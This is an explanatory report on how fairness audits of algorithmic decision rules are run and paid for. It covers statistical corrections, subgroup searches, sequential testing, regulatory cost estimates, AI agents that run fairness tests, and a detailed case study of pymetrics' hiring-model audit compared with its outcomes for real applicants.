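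Correcting for the number of tests can change an audit's conclusions considerably. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested one vendor's hiring rules job by job. The correction cut the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and on Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. The positions that were no longer flagged may still have been unfair, but the evidence for each was too weak after the correction.

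### Harmed groups that nobody listed

So far the tester has known which groups to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of unfairness that a short list of groups can miss. Suppose that a population is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race, and that a rule selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. The rule selects half of each race and half of each sex. A tester who compares races and sexes separately finds equal selection rates, even though the rule rejects every Black woman.

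Listing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, since 30 yes-or-no traits produce more than a billion combinations. A tester also cannot demand equality for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect rule is unfair to the set of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that fit a defined form, such as "Black and female and over 50".

They show that searching for a harmed group is essentially a prediction problem. The searcher tries to predict the rule's decisions from protected traits alone. If some combination of traits predicts refusals better than guessing, the people with that combination, or those without it, form a group with an unusual refusal rate. In the example, neither race nor sex alone helps predict the decisions, but together they predict every one.

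Computer scientists already had strong evidence that this kind of prediction problem is hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can find the harmed group in every possible population, even if the groups are defined by simple "and" combinations of traits. This result covers the worst case. Ordinary learning programs often do well on real data, and the researchers used fast regression methods to search a dataset with 18 protected traits. But if such a search finds nothing, a harmed group may still exist.

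Sample size is less of an obstacle here, because the number of cases needed grows roughly with the number of traits, not with the far larger number of combinations, provided that small groups get less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 30-point gap for 2% of people counts the same as a 1.2-point gap for 50%. This weighting can hide severe treatment of a small minority. Ferrara and colleagues also found that no single cut-off on the weighted score separated the gaps their test confirmed from the rest.

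*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents methods that need only the rule's outputs and the true outcomes for a held-out sample. One method bounds the gap for every group at once. It resamples the test data hundreds or thousands of times, each time recording the largest error across all groups after adjusting for group size, and uses those errors to set the margin. In large samples, all the bounds hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%, even if the tester chose the groups after looking at the data.

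Cherian and Candès's other method flags groups with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, so it limits only the average share of flags that are false. They applied it to 6,781 COMPAS records, with a limit of 10%, to find combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would not reveal. When there are too many groups to list, they recommend using one part of the data to find suspicious groups and the other to test them.

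Both methods are weak in small samples. In one simulation with 100 cases, the bounds held 84% of the time instead of the intended 90%, and they confirmed only 15% of the groups that met the performance standard. With 1,600 cases, they confirmed 74%.

Newer search methods are designed to get more from limited data. *FairTree* (2026) describes a search that uses a decision tree to divide people into groups on which the model performs differently. In simulations with 500 cases, one version of the search still had high power when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample. Another version, which randomly reshuffles the data, had low power regardless of the group's share.

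### Testing as the data arrive

An organisation that makes decisions every day may not want to wait for a fixed number of cases. But the 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single look at the data. If testers check after every case and stop at the first significant result, they are certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary bettor who starts with $1. Before each pair of applicants, one man and one woman, she stakes a fifth of her money on the man. Her money grows by 20% if the rule invites only the man, shrinks by 20% if it invites only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. When the rule invites men and women at equal rates, her expected gain is zero, and the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. The tester can check her money after every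 pair and report a gap when she reaches $20, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

With true rates of 50% and 40%, the rule invites only the man in 30% of pairs and only the woman in 20%. The bettor's money then grows by about 1% per pair and reaches $20 after about 300 pairs on average, compared with 388 people per group for the fixed test. Some runs take more than twice as long. The average also assumes a stake of a fifth, which is the best stake for this gap. A real tester does not know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in.

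The betting test will eventually detect any lasting gap between groups, but it does not guarantee how soon. Halving the gap makes the expected wait roughly four times as long. On credit, census and insurance data, repeating an ordinary test after each batch produced far too many false alarms, and correcting for the repetition usually made the ordinary test slower than the betting test. The betting test also remains valid if the organisation changes the rule while testing is under way.

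The bettor's winnings are an example of what statisticians call an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, describes the theory of e-values as the most technically novel development of the past decade. Research has since extended this approach to more fairness measures. A decision rule has equal true positive and false positive rates across groups when, among people with the same outcome, its decisions are independent of group membership. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a test for this kind of independence. Earlier betting tests required the tester to know exactly how either the decision or group membership depended on the outcome, but the new test can estimate this from the incoming data.

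*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors that are probably right at each moment from monitors that are probably right throughout the run. The first guarantee is weaker, because a monitor whose daily readings are each 95% reliable can still be wrong at some point during a year. Buyers of monitoring software should check which guarantee it offers.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) combines betting with the search for unlisted groups. The auditor, a person or a program, looks at the results so far, picks a suspicious group of cases, and bets that the system's performance on it falls below a required minimum. The auditor does not have to choose the groups or the stopping point in advance. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the system was weak could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

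The researchers also tested a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' housing, substance use and similar matters from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement without seeing the category labels.

A system passes such an audit when the data contradict the claim that this auditor would find a failure. In the simulations, weak auditors often passed faulty systems. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used the full number of cases set in advance. Their method compares each group with a minimum standard, not with another group, so two groups could both pass with a large gap between them.

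### What a small test can rule out

Suppose an employer tests a rule on 100 men and 100 women, and the rule invites 50 of the men and 44 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.88 and the gap is not statistically significant, so the rule passes on both counts. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 8 points in favour of women to 20 points in favour of men. The result is good evidence against a 30-point gap but not against a 10-point one. Since a smaller test is less likely to find a real gap, an organisation that mainly wants to pass has a reason to keep its test small.

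In a very large test, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant even though few people would call it a serious disadvantage. With 100,000 people per group, a gap of half a percentage point is significant. The size of the gap and its confidence interval are therefore more informative than a pass or a fail.

An organisation that wants positive evidence of fairness can reverse the burden of proof, as Singh and colleagues suggest for internal audits. The test then assumes that the gap exceeds a tolerated size unless the data refute this, so a small sample makes passing harder. If the rule really selects 50% of both groups, their formula gives about 1,570 people per group to show that one group's disadvantage is below 5 percentage points.

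Some of the bank's results are more certain than others. Its false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 11 to 19, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Its false discovery rates are both exactly 20%, but they come from only 500 refusals in Group A and 200 in Group B, so the true rates could differ by 6 points in either direction.

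## What testing costs and which steps need human judgement

Once the invented bank has complete records for its 2,000 borrowers, a computer can calculate every rate in its table in under a second. The rest of the test takes longer. Before the calculation, people have to decide which harm to look for and in which groups, and find reliable outcome data. They then have to explain any gap, decide whether it is acceptable, and approve or refuse the release.

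| Step | Who usually does it | What it consumes | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the harm | Managers, lawyers, ideally people the rule will affect | Meetings | Suggest harms known from similar systems |
| Choose groups and measure | The same people and a statistician | Meetings, legal advice | Suggest groups, calculate every measure |
| Obtain outcome labels and group membership | Data staff, outside suppliers | Money, months of waiting | Clean and combine records, estimate missing entries |
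| Run the numbers | A data scientist | Hours, sometimes a fee per query | Nearly all of it |
| Find the cause of a gap | A data scientist and someone who knows how the records arose | Days or months, often more data | Show which inputs produce the gap |
| Decide whether the gap is acceptable | Managers and lawyers, sometimes later a court | Meetings, legal advice | Apply a limit that people have set |
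| Approve or refuse release | A person with authority over the product | Little time, but personal responsibility | Block a release that breaks the limit |

### Before the calculation

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, describes an early procedure for companies to audit their own systems, adapted from practices in industries such as aerospace and medical devices. Testing is the fourth of its five stages. The auditors first set out what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then interview the people who built each part, and collect the documents that describe the data and the model. After the tests, they weigh the results against the company's stated principles and write a plan for reducing the risks, which can include not releasing the system. Employees can do this before release with full access to code and data, which outsiders rarely have.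 But they depend on the company for their salaries, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

The first stage largely determines which measure the bank should use. If the harm is that reliable borrowers get refused, the bank should compare false positive rates. If the harm is that a whole community is losing access to credit, it should compare selection rates. Software can calculate both, but the rule that does best on one may not do best on the other, so people have to decide whose complaint matters more.

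The next step, getting the data, is often the most expensive. Law, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, interviewed 11 people who trained models at one large technology company. Five described trouble with data on group membership. One worked on videos of people, and nobody had gone through them to record skin colour. Another had tried two suppliers of demographic data, found in spot checks that much of it was wrong, and decided not to pay "millions of dollars" for it. The sample was small and nearly half of the interviewees worked on personalised advertising, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common such problems are.

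Labels can cost even more to collect than data on group membership. Suppose the bank checks its refusals by lending to 100 people from each group who have both warning signs. About 160 of the 200 will default. If each default loses the bank $2,000, the experiment costs $320,000, less the interest from the 40 who repay. Even then, the bank would know each group's repayment rate only to within about 8 percentage points either way. Better software would hardly reduce this cost, because the bank needs to see what particular people do once they have a loan.

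### Running the numbers and explaining a gap

The calculation itself is cheap. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated for the European Commission what its planned AI rules would cost. They allowed about 28 hours for "proportionate testing" of one system, or roughly €900 at the hourly wage of €32 they used. That time has to cover safety and other fundamental rights as well as discrimination. It seems short for a first fairness test, but ample for rerunning an existing one.

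Testing costs more when an outside tester can reach a system only by sending it queries, as with many commercial language models. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries. It starts with a small sample spread across the groups, calculates the largest and smallest gap between groups that would fit the answers so far, and then picks further queries to narrow that range. In two case studies, it needed substantially fewer queries than three simpler sampling methods.

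Several testers can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a scheme in which each tester sends its own queries and passes only summary statistics to the others. The scheme includes a defence against testers who might collude with the system's provider and send invented numbers to make the system look fair. With either method, testers still need to choose queries that resemble the people the system serves, because a precise estimate for the wrong population can overstate or understate the gap.

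Finding the cause of a gap is harder to automate. Nine of the 11 practitioners whom Law and colleagues interviewed wanted a tool that finds causes in the training data, mostly so that they could fix the problem. At the bank, a program could retrain the model without the missed-payment record and measure how far the gap shrinks. But the bank's records don't show whether Group A's borrowers really miss more payments or whether their other lenders report missed payments more strictly, so somebody has to ask those lenders.

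The US health program that predicted costs instead of illness is a harder case, because checking its cost predictions for errors would have found little. An AI agent might well suggest comparing the scores with health records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, but the hospital would still have to release the records.

### Can software decide whether a gap is acceptable?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that judging fairness under EU law cannot be automated. The EU's Court of Justice decides case by case which people to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a gap must be. It has described the required gap in varying words and has never set a general figure comparable to the four-fifths rule. Even a large gap can be lawful if the organisation pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A programmer building the legal test into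 software would therefore have to invent a threshold.

The three do want software to produce the evidence. They propose a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, that judges and companies could both use. The tester first compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved. At the bank, Group A makes up 71% of those refused and 38% of those approved. The tester then repeats the comparison within categories that might legitimately explain the difference, such as income bands, and averages the results.

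The choice of categories can decide the test's result. If the bank compares only people with the same number of warning signs, the gap disappears, because its rule treats them all alike. That comparison is appropriate if the warning signs are a fair reason to refuse someone, which is what the applicant and the bank would be arguing about in court.

There is also a good case for automating more than most organisations do. Some of the people Law and colleagues interviewed relied on hunches and spot checks to find biases, and 10 of the 11 wanted automatic detection. Human discretion also carries a risk, because a company that picks its measure after seeing the results can pick one that it passes. If the bank writes down its measure and limit before the test, and a program blocks any rule that exceeds the limit, a manager who wants an exception has to ask for it openly.

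These arguments are convincing for calculating, searching and enforcing, but they don't establish where the limit should come from. One interviewee wanted more automation but thought that whether a pattern counts as a bias depends on the field and would be "very hard to determine without getting a human in the loop".

### Approval and outside audits

Some regulators want an identifiable person to be responsible for the final decision. California's 2025 privacy rules require companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Software can draft the assessment, but according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, someone with authority to take part in deciding whether the use goes ahead must review and approve it. A member of the company's executive management must also declare,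 under penalty of perjury, that the company carried out the assessments it reports.

An outside auditor can add credibility, but audits vary widely in how much work they involve. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares two audits of hiring software. In one, HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read the company's documents about one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

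The other vendor, Pymetrics, gave researchers at Northeastern University documents, data and source code. The researchers examined seven models, some chosen at random, and fed the code synthetic data to look for weaknesses. They did not tell the company in advance what they would examine, they kept the right to publish, and they received their funding before reporting results. But they did not publish bias statistics for the finished models.

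Brookings attributes part of the difference to money, since the consultancy depended on clients for its income and the academics did not. Two audits are too few to prove this, but consultancies do have an incentive to be less thorough. Thorough work requires skilled data scientists' time and more representative data, and a client may be equally happy with a cheaper report. Brookings recommends paying auditors before they deliver their results and barring them from other business with the client.

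### What governments expected companies to pay

Audit firms seldom publish their prices. The most detailed public figures come from governments that had to estimate what new rules would cost, and none of them gives a separate cost for fairness testing. The EU figures below come from Renda and colleagues, and the California figures come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's 2024 analysis of the draft rules and its final cost form, the *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in 2025.

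| Estimate | One-off or first year | Recurring, per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, one AI system | – | €29,277 | Training data, records, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| EU, outside assessment of one product | €16,800–23,000 | – | Paperwork and an independent assessor's fees |
| EU, new quality-management system | €193,000–330,000 | €71,400 | Company-wide procedures, which several products can share |
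| California draft, automated decisions | $21,874–32,810 | 15–30% of the first year | Notices, opt-outs, access requests, some discrimination testing |
| California draft, risk assessment | $6,768 | 15–30% of the first year | Only the work that existing law did not already require |
| California final, whole package | $6,058–65,312 | $20,431 | All of the new rules, including cybersecurity audits |

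The EU study's annual figure is about 17% of the €170,000 development cost of a hypothetical system. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, later corrected claims that applied this percentage to all AI investment (CEPS, 2021). The percentage applies only to high-risk systems, assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only at companies that do none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to cut the cost by about 36% by 2025.

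Other assumptions lower the estimate. Industry experts told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and the estimate leaves out consultants and outside lawyers. The study also predates the final law, but its breakdown is still useful. Human oversight is estimated to cost €7,764 a year, more than eight times as much as testing, and most of that pays for a tenth of a data scientist's working time.

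The researchers allowed up to 49 hours for the outside assessment, at €300 to €400 an hour, and up to 150 hours for the company's own paperwork. They compared their estimate with the price of security certificates for IT products, which is €25,000 to €35,000 in France and about €40,000 in the Netherlands. Experts at the study's workshop thought testing might cost more than the researchers assumed, because no common procedures for testing AI existed.

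To estimate the cost of California's rules on automated decisions, the California Privacy Protection Agency assumed that compliance would take one software developer four to six hours a day for 60 working days, and multiplied those 240 to 360 hours by an hourly wage of $91.14. It based the hours on its own reading of the new duties and on what industry experts had said about other parts of the regulatory package. For the risk assessment, it assumed 120 hours of extra organising and record-keeping. It noted that a complete assessment typically takes several employees months.

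The state then narrowed the rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that this cut the agency's ten-year cost estimate from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. One of the deleted requirements was to check that tools that identify or profile people by physical or biological traits do not discriminate. Companies may still list measures against discrimination as a safeguard in their risk assessments. Part of the saving therefore comes from dropping such checks, but the published totals do not show how much.

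### Paying again after a change

Both governments expected most of the expense to come early. This is plausible for procedures, forms and computer code, which a company can reuse, but less so for the data in a fairness test. The cost of repeating a test depends on what has changed.

If the bank only moves its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30, it can recalculate every measure from the same 2,000 records in minutes. If it retrains the model, it can test the new version on those records too, provided none of them were in the new training data. But each reuse makes the records a little less informative. Developers who keep adjusting a rule until it passes on the same 2,000 people will eventually fit it to those people's peculiarities, and the bank will need new records.

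Retesting costs the most when the model is put to a new use. If the bank wants to use the same model for small-business loans, it needs new labels, perhaps different groups, and a new discussion about harm, since a refusal may now cause several people to lose their jobs. This would cost far more than 15–30% of the first year's cost.

Time can limit testing as much as money can. California's final rules give companies at most 45 days to update a risk assessment after a material change. That is long enough for the bank to rerun its old test, but too short to find out whether new borrowers will repay a three-year loan.

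### Tests run by AI agents

Language-model agents can now carry out much of this sequence without a programmer. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works through a web page. After the user uploads a dataset, the agent summarises it, suggests which columns are protected traits and which one to predict, and proposes a fairness measure. It then fills in missing values, trains an ordinary model for comparison, and trains further models until the gap between groups is within the user's limit. The user can override the agent's suggestions.

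The researchers tried it on all 40 combinations of five language models, two training methods, two fairness measures and two standard datasets, one about incomes and one about law students' bar exams. Each time they asked for a gap of 5 percentage points, give or take one, and all 40 results fell between 4.1 and 6.0 points. The language models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better at programming, so this part of the work is probably easier to hand over today.

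Somebody should still read the output, as one of the 40 results shows. On the bar-exam data, 19 of the 20 models were right about 90% of the time, but the other was right only 72.5% of the time. That model met the fairness limit, so a release check based only on the gap would have passed it.

The agent also makes less visible choices, which users can object to only if they notice them. For example, one of its methods for filling in missing values uses demographic group. If it replaced a missing income with the average for the applicant's sex, a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications would enter the model with different incomes. A statistician might consider this careful work, but a US employment lawyer might consider it disparate treatment.

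Dai and colleagues did not test whether the agent picks sensible groups and measures. They chose the measures and the limit themselves, and ran the experiments on datasets that fairness researchers have used for years. A more revealing test would be to give an agent the health program's cost records and see whether it asks for data on illness. They also say that the agent saves development time, but they did not time anyone in their experiments.

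If agents took over only the calculations, the saving would be modest: having an agent do all 28 hours of testing in the EU estimate free of charge would cut the annual bill by about 3%. The bill would fall further if agents also wrote the documentation, which they can easily do. The bank would still have to spend $320,000 to learn about the people it refuses. It would also still need a manager willing to take responsibility for a rule under which reliable borrowers in one group are four times as likely to be refused as those in another.

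## Testing hiring rules by selection rate: one vendor before and after release

Comparing selection rates is the easiest fairness test to run because it needs no outcome labels. The hiring company pymetrics advertised its use of this test. Academics inspected the test in 2020, and a second group later obtained the scores of more than three million applicants. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company tested with what happened in use, which is rarely possible.

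### How pymetrics tested a model before release

pymetrics, now part of the assessment company Harver, screened job applicants by how they played 12 online games. Nobody won or lost. The software recorded how people played, as a guide to traits such as willingness to take risks, speed and trust. In the version that academics inspected, this produced 64 measurements per player.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company turned the measurements into a hiring rule. For each job, the employer chose usually 50 to 100 successful employees already in the role and had them play the games. A program then looked for measurements that distinguished them from a sample of earlier players. Applicants who played like the employees got high scores. The outcome label was therefore whether the employer had chosen someone as a successful employee,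 so a model could copy the managers' past prejudices.

pymetrics relied on its release test to catch this. It kept a separate set of more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. The program scored these players with each candidate model and calculated selection rates for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups. The lowest rate among the racial groups had to be more than 0.8 times the highest, and likewise for the sexes. A model had to pass at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. Employers typically saw applicants below the 50th percentile as "not recommended" and those above the 70th as "highly recommended".

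If a model failed, the program tried other combinations of measurements. If no combination both predicted well enough and passed, staff could reconsider with the employer which employees the model should imitate. If that did not help, pymetrics abandoned the model. The company also said that it repeated the test every year on actual applicants and replaced any model that failed.

### The 2021 audit

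Four researchers at Northeastern University carried out the pymetrics audit, which Brookings compared favourably with HireVue's. Under the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid $104,465 for about four months' work, several times the figure for an outside assessment in the EU's cost study. The company could read the findings 30 days before publication and have any repairs mentioned in the report, but it could not edit the findings. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, which states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

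The researchers tested whether the company's code did what the company claimed. They examined models from seven client projects but had the players' data for only one. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that race and sex were not inputs to the models.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues then tried to get a biased model past the test. They fed the program invented groups of employees in which white men were heavily over-represented, according to their full report on the audit, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. Each time, the program either found a model that passed or stopped without producing one.

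Nothing in the software prevented a pymetrics data scientist from uploading a model without running the test. To guard against this, the company used a checklist of more than 100 questions, which one data scientist filled in and a second reviewed. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable protection against carelessness and bad faith.

The researchers also examined missing data. Some players skipped games or parts of games, and pymetrics filled each blank with the median value for all players. This might have distorted Black players' results, because they had more blanks than other groups. The researchers tried six other ways of filling the blanks, and with each one the model's impact ratio stayed above 0.8 at all cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

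By agreement with pymetrics, the researchers did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or look at groups defined by both race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and their conclusions do not cover models that pymetrics customised for particular employers. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they had the data to recalculate impact ratios for only one model. The audit is good evidence that the standard code ran the test as described, but much weaker evidence about how the models treated applicants.

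Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that the test players might not resemble the applicants for a given job, a doubt that later proved important. The players had applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and had chosen to state their race. The company supplied figures showing that they came from 191 countries and that its models covered many occupations, but these figures could not resolve the doubt. The researchers considered the yearly retest a reasonable safeguard, although they had not audited that either.

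### What happened with real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022, which covered 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation. In the average position, 58% of applicants received a recommendation.

They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They could test only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The table gives their results before and after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for testing many positions, and its last three rows use the corrected results. The pooled impact ratios are calculated from their selection rates.

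| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
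| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate there | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

The pooled ratios all pass comfortably, which agrees with an earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics' own researchers, but some individual positions had large gaps. The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them. If Black applicants had succeeded at the top group's rate, 11,513 more of these applications would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the average gap in the affected positions was 25 points.

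The affected positions accounted for such a large share of Black applicants' applications partly because positions with many applicants are easier to flag. They averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with about 200 across all the positions tested. A position with fewer applicants and an equally wide gap could easily have gone unflagged.

The corrected counts are the better guide to how common adverse impact was. The uncorrected counts still matter to an employer because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a regulator may investigate a single position without asking how many others were tested.

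Adverse impact by sex was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. The results were worse when race and sex were combined, with 44% of Black women's applications going to positions that had adverse impact on Black women. This comparison is stricter because having more groups makes it more likely that one will have a very high selection rate. But pymetrics' standard release test did not check such combinations.

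About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, in some cases because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted both the people and the positions affected. They very likely did undercount the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may apply for different jobs or play the games differently from people who do not.

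### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the difference using the example of a vendor that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
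|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 300 of 500 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.75 for White applicants |
| Finance job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, even though the pooled figures are identical. Being favoured for warehouse work does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance. Under US guidelines, each job is also assessed separately, since the guidelines cover one employer's selection for one job.

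In the pymetrics data, though, dilution probably hid the gaps more than this kind of cancelling did, since only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants. A 29-point gap affecting 26% of Black applicants' applications adds only about 7.5 points to the pooled gap. White applicants had a pooled selection rate of 58.3%, so the ratio would have fallen below 0.8 only if the pooled gap had reached 11.7 points.

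Grouping similar jobs usually did not reveal the problem either. In business and financial jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, although 16 of the 115 positions tested had adverse impact on them. pymetrics instructed its staff, in an internal guide quoted by Wilson and colleagues, to repeat the analysis for every combination of position and location. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the official guidance on New York City's audit law, by contrast, appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers.

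### Why models that passed could fail later

Pooling explains why the vendor's overall figures looked better than those for single positions. It only partly explains why models that had passed the release test later produced adverse impact, because that test was also run on one model at a time. The records list 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many models served several positions and could have an acceptable ratio across all their applicants but a poor one for a single position.

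A more likely explanation is that the applicants differed from the test players. Including equal numbers from each group makes each group's selection rate more precise, but the rate for Black players still depends on which Black players are in the test. Suppose a model recommends 70% of fast players and 40% of slow ones. If half of each group in the test set is fast, both groups have a selection rate of 55%. But suppose the employer recruits Black and White applicants through different channels, so that 80% of its White applicants and only 30% of its Black applicants are fast. The selection rates become 64% for White applicants and 49% for Black applicants, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.77.

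Raghavan and Kim conclude in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a parity test (any test that compares groups' selection rates) gives a result for a model on a particular set of people, not for the model alone. A model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

The cut-off could also affect the impact ratio. For example, if 60 of 100 White applicants and 53 of 100 Black applicants score above a low cut-off, but only 30 and 18 score above a high one, the ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.60. pymetrics tested its models at two percentiles of the test players' scores, whereas Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5. In the average position, 58% of applicants passed that score, so it was slightly more lenient than the lower of pymetrics' two cut-offs. Ratios tend to be closer to 1 at lenient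 cut-offs, so the choice of 0.5 probably did not create most of the gaps, though it may have done so in positions where few applicants scored that high. Employers also used the scores in different ways, and some sorted applicants into three or five bands, so the study's cut-off does not match what every applicant faced.

Luck in the release test probably played a small part. The program used the same test players to search for a passing model and to approve it, which favours models that happen to suit those players. With roughly 2,000 players in each racial group, chance typically shifts the measured ratio by about 0.03. A model with a true ratio of 0.78 could pass by chance, but shifts this small cannot explain gaps of 29 points.

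Some models may also have reached employers without passing the standard test. In one of the seven projects that Wilson and colleagues saw, the test was changed extensively at the client's request. Separating these explanations would require comparing the models' release-test results with their results on real applicants for each of the 82 positions, at the same cut-offs. Bommasani and colleagues did not have a record of how the models were developed, and their results do not show whether pymetrics' yearly retests caught any of the failures.

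### What the applicant data can establish

The data clearly show that, among applicants who stated their race, recommendation rates differed widely by race in a substantial minority of positions. This does not prove that any employer broke the law, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of who would have done the job well and so could not tell whether a rule with a smaller gap would have served the employer equally well.

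The researchers did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. They assumed that people without a recommendation usually went no further, which is plausible because the average position attracted 2,404 applications. The study did not compare the same employers' hiring with and without the tool, so it is not enough to support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that such tools "increase racial bias". The results also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and software that reads résumés may behave differently.

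The records also show a harm that testing group selection rates would not detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. The likely reason is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so every model used the same results. Fortune (2026) highlighted that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected for all ten. That is also more than expected by chance, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people.

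These applicants were suitable for at least some jobs. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. An applicant rejected by several employers might have succeeded elsewhere, but had no way of knowing where. If this happened equally often in every racial group, all the impact ratios would be 1.

### Should developers train a rule to pass a parity test?

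Raghavan and Kim object to making a parity test the target of model development. When a court compares selection rates after hiring, a large gap suggests that something may be wrong and that the employer should explain it. A developer who keeps rebuilding a model until the gap disappears from the test data removes that warning, possibly without learning what caused the gap. The developer may also care more about avoiding a lawsuit than about treating applicants fairly.

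Their main technical complaint is that parity tests don't measure whether the selections are correct. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is suitable. A rule invites 40 men and 40 women, so the impact ratio is 1. Of the 40 men, 36 are suitable. Only 20 of the 40 women are, because the rule does no better for women than picking names at random. A suitable man then has a 72% chance of an invitation, and a suitable woman has a 40% chance. The employer also interviews many unsuitable women, and may wrongly conclude that women in general are less suitable.

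A developer can also improve the result by changing the test data. Adding well-qualified people from a disadvantaged group raises that group's measured selection rate without helping any real applicant. Wilson and colleagues reported no sign that pymetrics did this, but any company that chooses its own test set could.

A model can also pass at 0.8 and still put a group at a considerable disadvantage. In a later summary published by one of its clients, pymetrics calls ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 acceptable but "evidence of bias that should be monitored". Requiring only a ratio of 0.8 gives developers no reason to seek a less biased model, although pymetrics did tell its staff to choose the least biased model when several predicted equally well.

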